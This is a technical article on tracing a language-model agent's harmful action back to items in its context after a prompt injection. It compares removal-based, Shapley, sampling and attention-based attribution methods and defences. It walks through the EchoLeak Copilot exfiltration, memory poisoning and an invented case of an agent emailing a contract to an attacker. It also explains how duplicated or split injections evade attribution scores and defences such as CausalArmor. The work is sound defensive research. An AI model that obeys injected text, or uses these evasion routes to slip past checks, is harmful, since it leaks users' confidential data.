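# Attributing a language model's behaviour to items in its context after a prompt injection

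## What an investigator needs to know after a prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It may be in a web page, an email, a shared document or a note that an AI assistant saved in an earlier session, and it does harm when the model acts on it, for example by sending a confidential file to a stranger. An investigator then has to work out which of the texts in the model's input caused the output. Researchers call this attribution, or context traceback. It usually produces an attribution score, a number for how much one text contributed to a given output under a stated method. To interpret the score, the investigator needs to know how a model's input is assembled and what "caused" means.

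### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probabilities depend only on the model's trained weights and this sequence, which is called its context.

Applications assemble the context from pieces. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding assistant does this. The prompt is a "list of items", and each item in the initial prompt has a role. In descending order of priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The application places tool definitions, a developer's note on file permissions, standing instructions gathered from several places, and a description of the working directory before the user's message. Other applications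 add documents retrieved by a search step, or notes from earlier sessions. Each separable piece is a context item, and the items in one context can have different authors, such as the software vendor, the user, a colleague, or a stranger who sent an email.

Nothing in the model enforces the roles as a security boundary. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains how prompt injection differs from SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no equivalent, because instructions and data both arrive as tokens and the model only predicts the next token.

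Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that role tags have little influence on which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, it gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. When the researchers re-tagged the whole conversation as user text, the same tokens still scored 85% for reasoning and only 2% for "user", so the writing style had outweighed the tag. These figures come from one conversation and one model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured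 role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. An investigator therefore cannot infer from an item's label how the model treated it.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. As Bolin describes it, the model either produces a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. In the latter case the surrounding software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. *AttriGuard* (2026), a proposed defence against injection, has a compact notation for this. At step $t$ the context is

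$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, the $A$s are the agent's past actions and the $O$s are the observations that came back. The model samples the next action $A_t$ given $H_t$, the software adds the new observation $O_t$, and the result is $H_{t+1}$. The ordered record of all this, including anything the agent reads from or writes to memory, is the trajectory.

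Context accumulates as an agent works. In Codex, each prompt contains the previous one in full, so a text that entered at step 2 is still there at step 40 unless the software has replaced the history with a shorter summary. The model's own output is added too, so a plan written at one step is part of the context at the next. An injected instruction can therefore be in the context for some time before it affects what the agent does. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this delayed takeover. In the paper's example, an agent reads a calendar entry, searches some email, and breaks the rules only at the third step, when it sends a message.

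### Indirect injection and EchoLeak

An injection is indirect when it arrives in content the model was only meant to read. In David C's example, a job applicant with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in a CV to tell the recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

The best-known case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to its user's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions have no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question about work and the retrieval step pulls the email into the context alongside internal documents. Copilot then follows the instructions. Its answer, which gives no sign that an outside email influenced it, includes confidential details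 in a form that the employee's software sends to the attacker without a click.

The security firm Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists severity scores of 9.3 out of ten from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. It gives the exploitation status as "none", so EchoLeak was a research demonstration with no known theft.

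Memory can stretch the gap between cause and harm further. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes memory poisoning as an attack in two phases. The first phase stores the malicious text, and the second, usually in a later run, retrieves it and does the damage. Sometimes the attacker edits a stored document outside the application, so the application's logs cover only the second phase.

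### Explaining an output that has already occurred

Most work on prompt injection tries to stop it. Detectors look for malicious instructions in a context, and preventive defences try to keep the model on its task whatever the context contains. Forensics starts later, with a particular output that the model has already produced. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) lists some ways such an output comes to light: a developer's test, a user's complaint, a fact-checking system, or an alarm from a detector. A detector may establish that a context contains an injection without showing where it is, so an investigator may still have to find it.

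Prompt injections will continue to cause incidents for some time. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Almost no attacks had succeeded against one defended model, MetaSecAlign 8B, on earlier benchmarks with short inputs, but a simple attack succeeded every time on a set of synthetic academic papers. The model is small, so the result does not transfer directly to the largest commercial systems, but it shows that a good score on short inputs is a poor predictor of behaviour on long ones.

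Forensics and live defence can share techniques. Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry re-runs the agent under altered contexts, recording the proposed tool calls without executing them, and uses the comparison to clean the context before the next action. An investigator can make the same comparison without the time pressure, but needs a more precise answer. According to Cai and colleagues, an investigation aims to find the entry point, repair the damage and prevent a repeat. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from a suspicious tool call and separates the injection source (say, the web page containing the instruction) from the injection point (the tool call that fetched the page). Cai and colleagues locate the entry point at a lower level, in a line of the application's source code. In one of their cases, an analyst who had already used the logs to narrow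 the possibilities still faced 1,518 candidate function calls. By attributing the harmful output to context items before starting that search, the analyst can learn which text to trace.

### The contract for Alice

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alice. The agent looks Alice up in the company directory. Its context also contains an email from outside the company, with an injected instruction to send the contract to a different address. A memory note from an earlier session, also in the context, repeats the instruction. The agent writes a short plan and then sends the contract to the attacker.

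| Symbol | What it is | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ | The request to email the contract to Alice | The user |
| $D$ | The directory result with Alice's real address | A directory the application trusts |
| $E$ | The email with the injected instruction | An outside sender |
| $M$ | The memory note repeating the instruction | An earlier session of the agent |
| $P$ | The plan | The model, with $R$, $D$, $E$ and $M$ in context |
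| $Y$ | The tool call that sends the contract | The model, with all of the above in context |

"What caused the call?" can mean at least four things here.

Attributing the call to items in the context can mean finding which items influenced it, in the sense that changing them would have changed its probability. Perhaps all of them did. The directory result may well have made the call less likely by giving the model a correct address. The user's request had a large influence but was not part of the attack.

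An investigator may also want to know which items were necessary. Without the request, the agent would have sent nothing. The email and the note are harder to assess because either one can be enough. In an invented example, the agent sends the contract to the attacker in 90 of 100 re-runs with both present, 88 with only the note, 87 with only the email, and 1 with neither. Deleting only the email lowers the rate by 2 points and deleting only the note lowers it by 3, so each looks harmless when tested alone, but deleting both lowers it by 89. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case, in which an injected instruction and an ordinary sentence are each enough to make a model give the same release date for a television series. In the contract case, an investigator might blame the email, delete it, and leave the note in memory for the next session.

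An investigator also needs to know how the email led to the call. The email may have shaped the plan, which the call then carried out, or the model may have taken the address straight from the email while composing the call, whatever the plan contained. The plan is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome, and a safeguard that inspects plans helps only to the extent that the email's effect passed through the plan. The step that does the visible damage is often a poor place to look for the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives an injected message, decides on a refund and then issues it. Blaming the call that issued the refund misses the decision one step earlier.

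The last question is whether an item was allowed to have the influence it had. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank transfer to Alice for which the agent must look up the account number. The number has to influence the transfer, but that doesn't give the lookup tool authority to choose who gets the money. In the contract case, the application's rules let the directory supply an address and don't let the email or the note replace it. An investigator has to learn this from the rules, because measuring an item's influence doesn't show whether that influence was allowed.

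### Graphs, interventions and baselines

Answering the first three questions requires a way to express "what would have happened if". A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever changing one variable, with everything else fixed, could change another. In the contract case, arrows run from $R$, $D$, $E$ and $M$ to the plan $P$, and from all five to the call $Y$. An investigator can draw most of this from the trajectory, because an item that was absent from a model call's context cannot have affected that call directly. But if the trajectory includes the earlier session in which the agent wrote the note, and the agent had already read the email, the graph also needs an arrow from $E$ to $M$. Removing the email from the final context then has a different result from preventing it from ever arriving.

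An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream respond. The usual notation is $do(\cdot)$. Write $Y=1$ when the contract goes to the attacker, $e$ for the email as it stood and $e_0$ for whatever takes its place. The effect of the email is then

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid do(E=e)) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid do(E=e_0)),$$

with the other items left as they were. Reading the log is no substitute for this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The email in the contract case might have been inert, with the note doing all the work, and the transcript would look the same. The investigator has to restore the run and continue it with a change, which depends on what the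 application recorded.

The effect has no definite size until the investigator chooses the baseline, $e_0$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) explains that when we hold one thing responsible for an outcome, we implicitly compare that outcome with what happens in the thing's absence. For a network that recognises objects in pictures, a black image is a natural way to represent absence, but text has no equally obvious baseline. The investigator could delete the email, replace it with neutral text of the same length, or cut only the injected sentence. If the contract happened to be attached to that same email, deleting the email would stop the agent from sending anything, and the email would get a high score for a reason unrelated to the attack. Cutting only the injected sentence comes closer to what the investigator wants to know.

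Because software samples each token at random, the same context can lead to different calls, and, as Shah stresses, an intervention yields a distribution of outcomes rather than a single answer. Suppose the agent sends the contract to the attacker 60% of the time whether or not the email is there. A single re-run without the email will still be harmless 40% of the time, and an investigator who tried only once could easily blame the email. More re-runs reduce this uncertainty, but slowly. With 100 re-runs on each side, the standard error of the difference between 90% and 88% is about 4.4 percentage points, so the 2-point effect in the invented example would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

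An investigator who changes one step and re-runs the later ones must also choose between fresh random draws and the original ones. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, distinguishes these two options and measures every effect against the run that actually happened. Fresh draws can mislead, because redoing an early, irrelevant step also redoes the decisive step that follows it. In Mahale's constructed four-step example, fresh draws gave a step with no connection to the outcome the same score as the decisive one. Reusing the original draws, a technique called common random numbers, gave the irrelevant step a score of zero.

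## Attribution by removing or replacing context items

An investigator can measure how much an item influenced an output by removing the item from the context and seeing what changes. This is called removal, or ablation. Ablation methods differ mainly in which items they remove together and how many model calls they need.

### Leave-one-out scoring

The simplest method takes out one item at a time. If the context $C$ holds items $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and the model produced the output $y$, the leave-one-out score of item $c_i$ is

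$$s_i = \log p(y \mid C) - \log p(y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}),$$

the fall in the log-probability of $y$ when $c_i$ is missing. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that removal halves the probability of the output. A score of zero means no change, and a negative score means that the item was holding the output back, as Alice's real address may have done in the contract case. Scoring $n$ items takes $n+1$ calls to the model, as Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, count them: one with the full context and one for each removal.

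Software appends the same recorded output to each edited context and runs the model once to get the probability of every output token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output. Because the model generates no new text, this probability has no sampling noise, and it can be used to detect changes in the likelihood of outputs too rare to appear in any practical number of re-runs.

In regeneration, the model instead writes a new output from the edited context, preferably many times, and the investigator counts how often the harmful action recurs. The two procedures can disagree. In an invented example, the contract agent's context also contains a style guide, from which the model took the subject line of its message. Removing the guide cuts the probability of the exact recorded call from 40% to 0.4%, a score of 4.6, because the model now writes a different subject line. However,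 it still sends the contract to the attacker as often as before. Leave-one-out has correctly measured the guide's influence on the wording of the call, but the investigator wanted to know what influenced the choice of recipient.

A partial remedy is to score only the tokens that matter, here the address. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores a selected statement by its probability given the context and everything the model wrote before it. The paper also describes a weakness of this method. For example, if a model reads that a man was born in 1990, writes down his year of birth, and then writes his age, removing the source hardly changes the probability of the age, because the year of birth is still in the model's own text. Similarly, in the contract case, if the plan names the attacker's address and stays in the context, the email can score near zero for a call that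 it caused.

Regeneration avoids the wording problem, but the investigator then needs a rule for deciding when two outputs count as the same action. For models that do not reveal probabilities, a version of TracLLM by Wang and colleagues compares the regenerated text with the recorded output using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. This comparison suits short factual answers but works poorly for tool calls, because two calls that differ only in the recipient's address overlap almost completely.

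### Duplicated and split injections

Leave-one-out fails in the contract case because the email and the note each carry the whole injection. An attacker can also split an injection across the two texts so that neither does harm alone. For example, the email could tell the agent to send contracts to the archive, and the note could give the attacker's address as the archive's. The table compares the two attacks, using the invented rates from the contract case for the duplicated injection and similar invented rates for the split injection. Scores are in percentage points.

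| | Duplicated injection | Split injection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful re-runs per 100, email and note present | 90 | 90 |
| Email only | 87 | 1 |
| Note only | 88 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score, email / note | 2 / 3 | 89 / 89 |
| Effect of adding the text alone, email / note | 86 / 87 | 0 / 0 |
| Shapley value, email / note | 44 / 45 | 44.5 / 44.5 |
| Interaction | −84 | +89 |

If the attacks always worked and the agent never made the mistake without them, leave-one-out would give each duplicate a score of zero and each half of the split injection a score equal to the full effect. The scores for the two halves would then add up to twice the actual effect.

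Adding each text alone to a context without the other gives the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues use a similar measure, which they call single text contribution: they give the model one text at a time as its whole context and measure the probability of the output. Running both tests takes about $2n$ calls and lets an investigator tell a duplicated injection from a split one. The two tests together still miss some attacks. If any two of three texts are enough for the attack to work, removing one leaves two that still work, and adding one alone does nothing. Every text then scores zero on both tests, even though removing all three would stop the attack.

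Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, take every combination into account. Write $v(S)$ for the probability of the output when the context contains only the set of items $S$. The Shapley value of item $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ items. This is the item's added effect, averaged over all orders in which the items could arrive. With two items there are two orders. In the duplicated injection, the email adds 86 points if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives after the note, an average of 44. The note adds 87 or 3, an average of 45. The values sum to 89, the whole difference between having both texts and having neither, and Shapley values always add up in this way.

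For the split injection the values are 44.5 each. The two attacks therefore look almost identical, although they call for different repairs. Deleting the note stops the split injection and does next to nothing about the duplicated one. What separates them is the interaction,

$$v(\{E,M\}) - v(\{E\}) - v(\{M\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is strongly negative when the texts duplicate each other and strongly positive when they depend on each other. An investigator who reports Shapley values for a few suspect texts should report the interactions with them.

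An equal split makes more sense when the aim is to share credit. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses Shapley values to credit the web sources behind an answer in generative search, where some sources complement each other and others compete with the same information. Two sites that supplied the same fact can reasonably share the credit for it. An investigator, however, needs to know which sets of texts would have to be removed to prevent the behaviour. Splitting also helps an attacker who repeats an injection. If ten copies are each sufficient, each gets a tenth of the effect, about 9 points in the contract case, and a harmless document with an effect of 10 points ranks above all of them.

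*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeating a text should not make it look more important. Its score, RISE, measures how much information an item carries about the output beyond what the rest of the context supplies. The paper gives the example of two people who give the same directions to a café, where the credit should go mainly to the first. Under the RISE formula, however, each speaker is redundant given the other, so both get zero, as the paper's own result on exact duplicates states. An investigator using RISE can therefore miss an injection that appears twice in the context, as can happen with leave-one-out.

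A low score may also mean that the model learned the fact in training and didn't need the document. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tests for this by converting the positive leave-one-out scores into shares and labelling any item with a below-average share as covered by the model's existing knowledge. Two copies of an injection that both score zero would also get that label. Removing the suspect texts together shows which explanation is correct, but a context of 200 items has 19,900 pairs, so an investigator needs a way to choose which combinations to try.

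### Random removals and a fitted model

ContextCite tries combinations at random. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide the context into items, usually sentences, and proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random list $v$ of ones and zeros, one entry per item, with each item having an even chance of staying in.
2. Build the context that contains only the items marked 1 and compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original output.
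3. Convert this to a logit, $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. After $m$ such draws, fit a linear model that predicts $g(v)$ from $v$, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

The fitting method is LASSO, which finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(g(v_j) - b - w \cdot v_j\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

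The last term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the method can work with fewer draws than items. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 draws were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences had most of the weight, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

In theory, the number of calls grows in proportion to $k \log n$, where $k$ is the number of items that matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked that $k$ is small by removing sentences one at a time and counting those whose removal changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. In 95% of cases, there were no more than 11 such sentences for news summaries and 6 for question answering. Because the check removes only one sentence at a time, it does not count sentences that duplicate one another.

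The linear model is weakest when items are duplicated, as the paper acknowledges. If there are two copies, either of which is enough to produce the effect, and no penalty term, each copy's fitted weight is half the effect, the same as its Shapley value. With more copies, the weights shrink much faster than the Shapley values. A copy makes a difference only in draws that leave out all the others, so with five copies each gets a weight of a sixteenth of the effect, compared with a Shapley value of a fifth. A small number of draws may also miss the effect completely. All five copies are absent together in one draw out of 32 on average, so a run of 32 draws has a 36% chance of containing no such draw, and therefore no evidence that the injection did anything.

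Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend leaving a few random removals out of the fit and checking whether the fitted model predicts their results. This check takes little compute and is worth doing, but it also misses the effect of duplicated text if none of those removals takes out every copy. An investigator who already suspects duplication can add removals that take out all the similar texts at once.

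### Searching a long context

Exact Shapley values require the probability of the output under all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ items. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies them to retrieved documents, notes that this is feasible only for a small number of documents. The usual approximation adds the items one by one in $e$ random orders and averages the change in probability from adding each item. This takes about $e \cdot n$ model calls, which is still a lot for a long context.

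TracLLM reduces the number of model calls by searching in groups. It halves the context repeatedly until there are more than $K$ groups, where $K$ is the number of texts to find. It then scores each group, keeps the best $K$, halves those and scores again, until every remaining group is a single text. With 200 texts and $K=5$, the search starts with eight groups of 25, which shrink to about 12, 6, 3 or 4, 1 or 2, and finally single texts. These six rounds have at most ten groups each and require at most 58 additions per random order, instead of 200. The number of calls grows with $K \cdot e \cdot \log n$, and each call takes less compute as the context shrinks.

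Wang and colleagues prove that this search, with Shapley values as the group score, finds all the responsible texts either when any one of them is enough to produce the output or when all of them are needed. The proof requires that $K$ be at least the number of responsible texts and that no other text affect the output. Real attacks can fit neither case, for example when one document is sufficient alone and two others are sufficient together. The search also never restores a discarded group, so if it drops the group containing half of a split injection, the other half loses its effect in every later round.

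One of TracLLM's two refinements is to average only the largest fifth of an item's added effects. The paper's example is a context with two sentences, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Each sentence helps the model conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only if the other is already there, so the orders in which it is added first lower its average. In the two-text attacks above, this refinement raises every score from about 44 to between 86 and 89. The same should hold for up to five copies of an injection, because each copy is added first in at least a fifth of the orders. The scores no longer add up to the total effect, which is acceptable when searching for suspect items but means the scores can't be used as shares of responsibility.

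The other refinement is to run several scoring methods and keep each text's highest score. This makes sense because the methods miss different kinds of injection. Single text contribution catches duplicated injections, and leave-one-out catches split ones.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

In AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues keep leave-one-out as the target and combine several techniques to compute it faster. Each technique relies on its own assumption.

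Caching needs the weakest assumption, which is that a model's intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. This holds for most language models because they process text from left to right. When software removes the fortieth item, it can reuse the results for the first 39. Over all the removals, this saves about half the computation and changes the scores only by rounding error.

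Testing paragraphs before sentences reduces the number of model calls. For a context of 200 sentences in 20 paragraphs, the software first removes whole paragraphs one at a time, which takes 21 calls, and keeps the two with the highest scores. It then removes sentences one at a time from a context containing only those two paragraphs, which takes another 21 calls. This method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. An attacker can break the assumption by putting copies of an injection in different paragraphs. Each of those paragraphs then scores near zero, and the software may discard them.

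A proxy is a smaller model that scores the larger model's output. The number of calls stays the same, but each one takes less compute, roughly in proportion to the model's size. In the same tests, scores from a model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. The proxy can also produce a shortlist for the larger model to score again. Combining the techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings.

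Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out values to within an error of order $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls, however many items there are. They prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The algorithm slightly reduces the influence of items instead of deleting them, measures how the output changes, and extrapolates to full removal. This requires access to the model's internals, and each call also has to compute derivatives. The guarantee holds only if the model is stable, meaning that the higher-order terms in the extrapolation shrink quickly. Even a perfect estimate would give each of two copies of an injection a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other in place.

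The table shows how much computation each method needs for a context of 200 items. Sampled Shapley and TracLLM use 20 random orders here, and TracLLM is set to find five texts.

| Method | Calls in general | Calls for 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | 201 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | out of reach |
| Sampled Shapley values | about $e \cdot n$ | 4,000 |
| ContextCite | chosen by the user; theory suggests order $k \log n$ | 32 to 256 in the paper's tests |
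| TracLLM with Shapley | order $K \cdot e \cdot \log n$ | about 1,160 |
| AttriBoT, hierarchy only | one per paragraph, then one per surviving sentence, plus two | 42 |

### Removal as a check on proposed tool calls

Two defences remove context items to test whether the user's request or some outside text caused a tool call. They do this when the agent proposes the call, before any harm happens.

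Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, act only on privileged calls, such as sending a message or writing a file. For a proposed call $Y$ they compute leave-one-out scores for the user's request $U$ and for each untrusted item $S$, which in their implementation is one tool result. They divide each score by the number of tokens in $Y$, so that long calls do not get larger scores than short ones. With $\bar\Delta$ for the result, the defence flags an item when

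$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau.$$

At the default setting, $\tau = 0$, an item is flagged only if it scores higher than the user's request. A larger $\tau$ flags more items. A second model then rewrites the flagged items to remove instructions. A placeholder replaces any reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged item, because that reasoning may support the attacker's action and lead the agent back to it. The agent then chooses its action again.

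The rule suits an injection that adds an action the user never asked for, because removing the user's request then makes little difference to the call. The contract case is harder. Suppose removing the request lowers the rate of the harmful call from 90% to 1%. On the log scale, before dividing by length, the request scores 4.5, while the email and the note score 0.02 and 0.03, so the rule flags neither of them at $\tau = 0$. Without the note, the email would still only score about the same as the request, because the call needs both. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker might escape detection by spreading influence over many items, but think this is difficult in practice because instructions in ordinary language tend to concentrate their effect. Duplication is easier, since the attacker only has to plant the same text twice. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring groups of items as future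 work.

CausalArmor also depends on a proxy. Commercial interfaces generally do not score a fixed output, so Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open model, computes the scores for agents such as Gemini. This assumes that the same texts influence both models. An injection that influences the agent but not the proxy would get too low a score. The evidence from AttriBoT covers only question answering within one model family. Kim and colleagues could not compare the proxy's scores with Gemini's directly, so they tested whether the whole defence stopped attacks. In slides for a July 2026 conference, they say it is an open question how closely the proxy's scores match the larger model's.

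AttriGuard does without probabilities. At each step it runs the agent a second time on a rewritten history and checks whether the proposed call appears again. *AttriGuard* defines the quantity it is after as the control effect of a call $c$,

$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p(c \mid H_t) - \log p(c \mid H_t^{(0)}),$$

where $H_t$ is the real history and $H_t^{(0)}$ is an ideal version in which the tool results still inform the agent but no longer steer it. A language model approximates that version by rewriting the tool results in up to three ways. It turns structured data that resembles a tool call into plain sentences, changes "you should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent, and weakens claims that some action is required. This is replacement with a carefully chosen baseline, where CausalArmor simply deletes.

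A call fails the survival test if the second run contains no call to the same tool, and passes if it contains one with the same arguments. If the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard rewrites all the tool results at once, so a duplicated injection does not escape detection as it can with leave-one-out, provided that every copy reached the agent as a tool result. But the test does not show which result was responsible. To find out, an investigator would have to restore the original texts one at a time or in groups.

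The rewritten view assumes that instructions can be separated from information. An email that says "Alice's address has changed" and gives the attacker's address contains no instruction to remove. The rewritten version would still report the new address, and the agent might well repeat the call with it. The replay also keeps the agent's past actions word for word, including any reasoning, so that harmless differences in planning don't accumulate between the two runs. But if a plan the agent wrote at an earlier step names the attacker's address, that address is still present in the second run.

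### What removal assumes

The baseline has to represent the item's absence in a way that fits the investigator's question. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes a fixed neutral replacement from one drawn at random from realistic alternatives. In the contract case, the email might be replaced with an empty message or with another email from the same inbox, with the effect averaged over many such emails. The investigator can draw from all the emails or only from those that fit the same conversation. Averaging over ordinary emails measures what this email did beyond what an ordinary email would have done, which is usually closer to what an investigator wants to know than a comparison with an empty message.

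The division into items also affects the scores. If one tool result contains twenty emails and only one carries the injection, a single score covers all twenty, and removing the result also removes the nineteen harmless emails. If the boundary between two passages falls in the middle of an injected instruction, a single cause is split across two items. Removing a small item can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and he sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

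The model also has to handle edited contexts normally, or the score partly measures its reaction to a strange input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared five ways of removing random tokens and found that ordinary models lost much more accuracy with some methods than with others. It proposed training models on inputs with parts missing, but people investigating a deployed agent can rarely do this. Removing larger items reduces the problem. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020), a classifier could tell texts with missing words from intact ones, but for most language models it did little better than chance when whole sentences were missing. Both papers tested language models that predate agents. In an agent's history, deleting a tool result leaves a tool call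 with no reply, which the model may seldom have seen in training, so an empty or neutral reply is probably the safer edit.

The choice of method depends on the investigator's access to the model. Leave-one-out and ContextCite as described here need the probability of a fixed output, ideally from the same version of the model that produced it. An investigator with only a commercial interface must use a proxy or regenerate the output many times. Regenerating it 100 times for each of 200 items requires 20,000 outputs.

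A single number per item is a fair summary of the items' effects only if interactions between them are small, which depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose the probability of a harmful call is 10% with neither of two items in the context, 20% with either one, and 40% with both. On a log-probability scale, the two effects add up exactly. On the probability scale, each item alone adds 10 percentage points but the two together add 30, so the interaction is 10 points. An investigator should choose the scale before looking for interactions, and remove the suspect items together as well as separately.

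## Attribution from attention weights

A language model computes attention weights whenever it processes text. These weights determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, so an investigator with access to them can score every context item from one run or a few dozen, whereas removal methods often need hundreds. But a weight describes one step of the computation, and a large weight on an item does not by itself show that the item changed the output.

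### How attention works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For the token it is updating, a head computes a query vector $q$. For that token and every earlier one, it also computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The match between query and key sets the weight, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

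$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_n \exp(q \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, and they determine how much of each token's value vector the head copies.

Suppose the contract agent is about to write the recipient's address, and one head can attend to only three tokens. Their matching scores are 1.95, 0 and 0.69, which the formula turns into weights of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. In this invented example, each token's value has two numbers. The first pushes the model towards the attacker's address and the second towards Alice's.

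| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | 0.70 | (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.07, 0.07) | −4% |
| Alice's address, from the directory | 0.10 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.30) | 17% |
| Attacker's address, from the email | 0.20 | (4, 0) | (0.80, 0) | 87% |

The output is (0.73, 0.37), which favours the attacker. The last column uses a measure from Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*:

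$$c_j = \frac{\langle o, \alpha_j v_j\rangle}{\|o\|^2} = \alpha_j \,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|}\,\cos(o, v_j).$$

A token's contribution thus depends on its weight, the size of its value, and whether that value points the same way as the output. In this example, the start of the text gets 70% of the attention, but its contribution is slightly negative. A real model repeats this calculation in hundreds of heads or more for every token it processes.

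### Large weights, small contributions and relays

Real models often attend heavily to a token at the start of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that the weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is of much use to a head, so the surplus goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), the same head can be useful for some tokens and add almost nothing for others, so an investigator can't simply sort heads into active and idle ones.

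*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured the mismatch between attention and contribution to the output in models that process images as well as text. In model families with full attention, sinks within the image received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the size of the output. In the Gemma 4 layers that can attend only to nearby tokens, however, sinks had values of ordinary size, so removing them sharply changed the output's direction. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise observes that a sink with a large value can dominate a head's output. Ignoring every heavily weighted token would therefore be as unsafe as assuming that each one strongly influenced the output.

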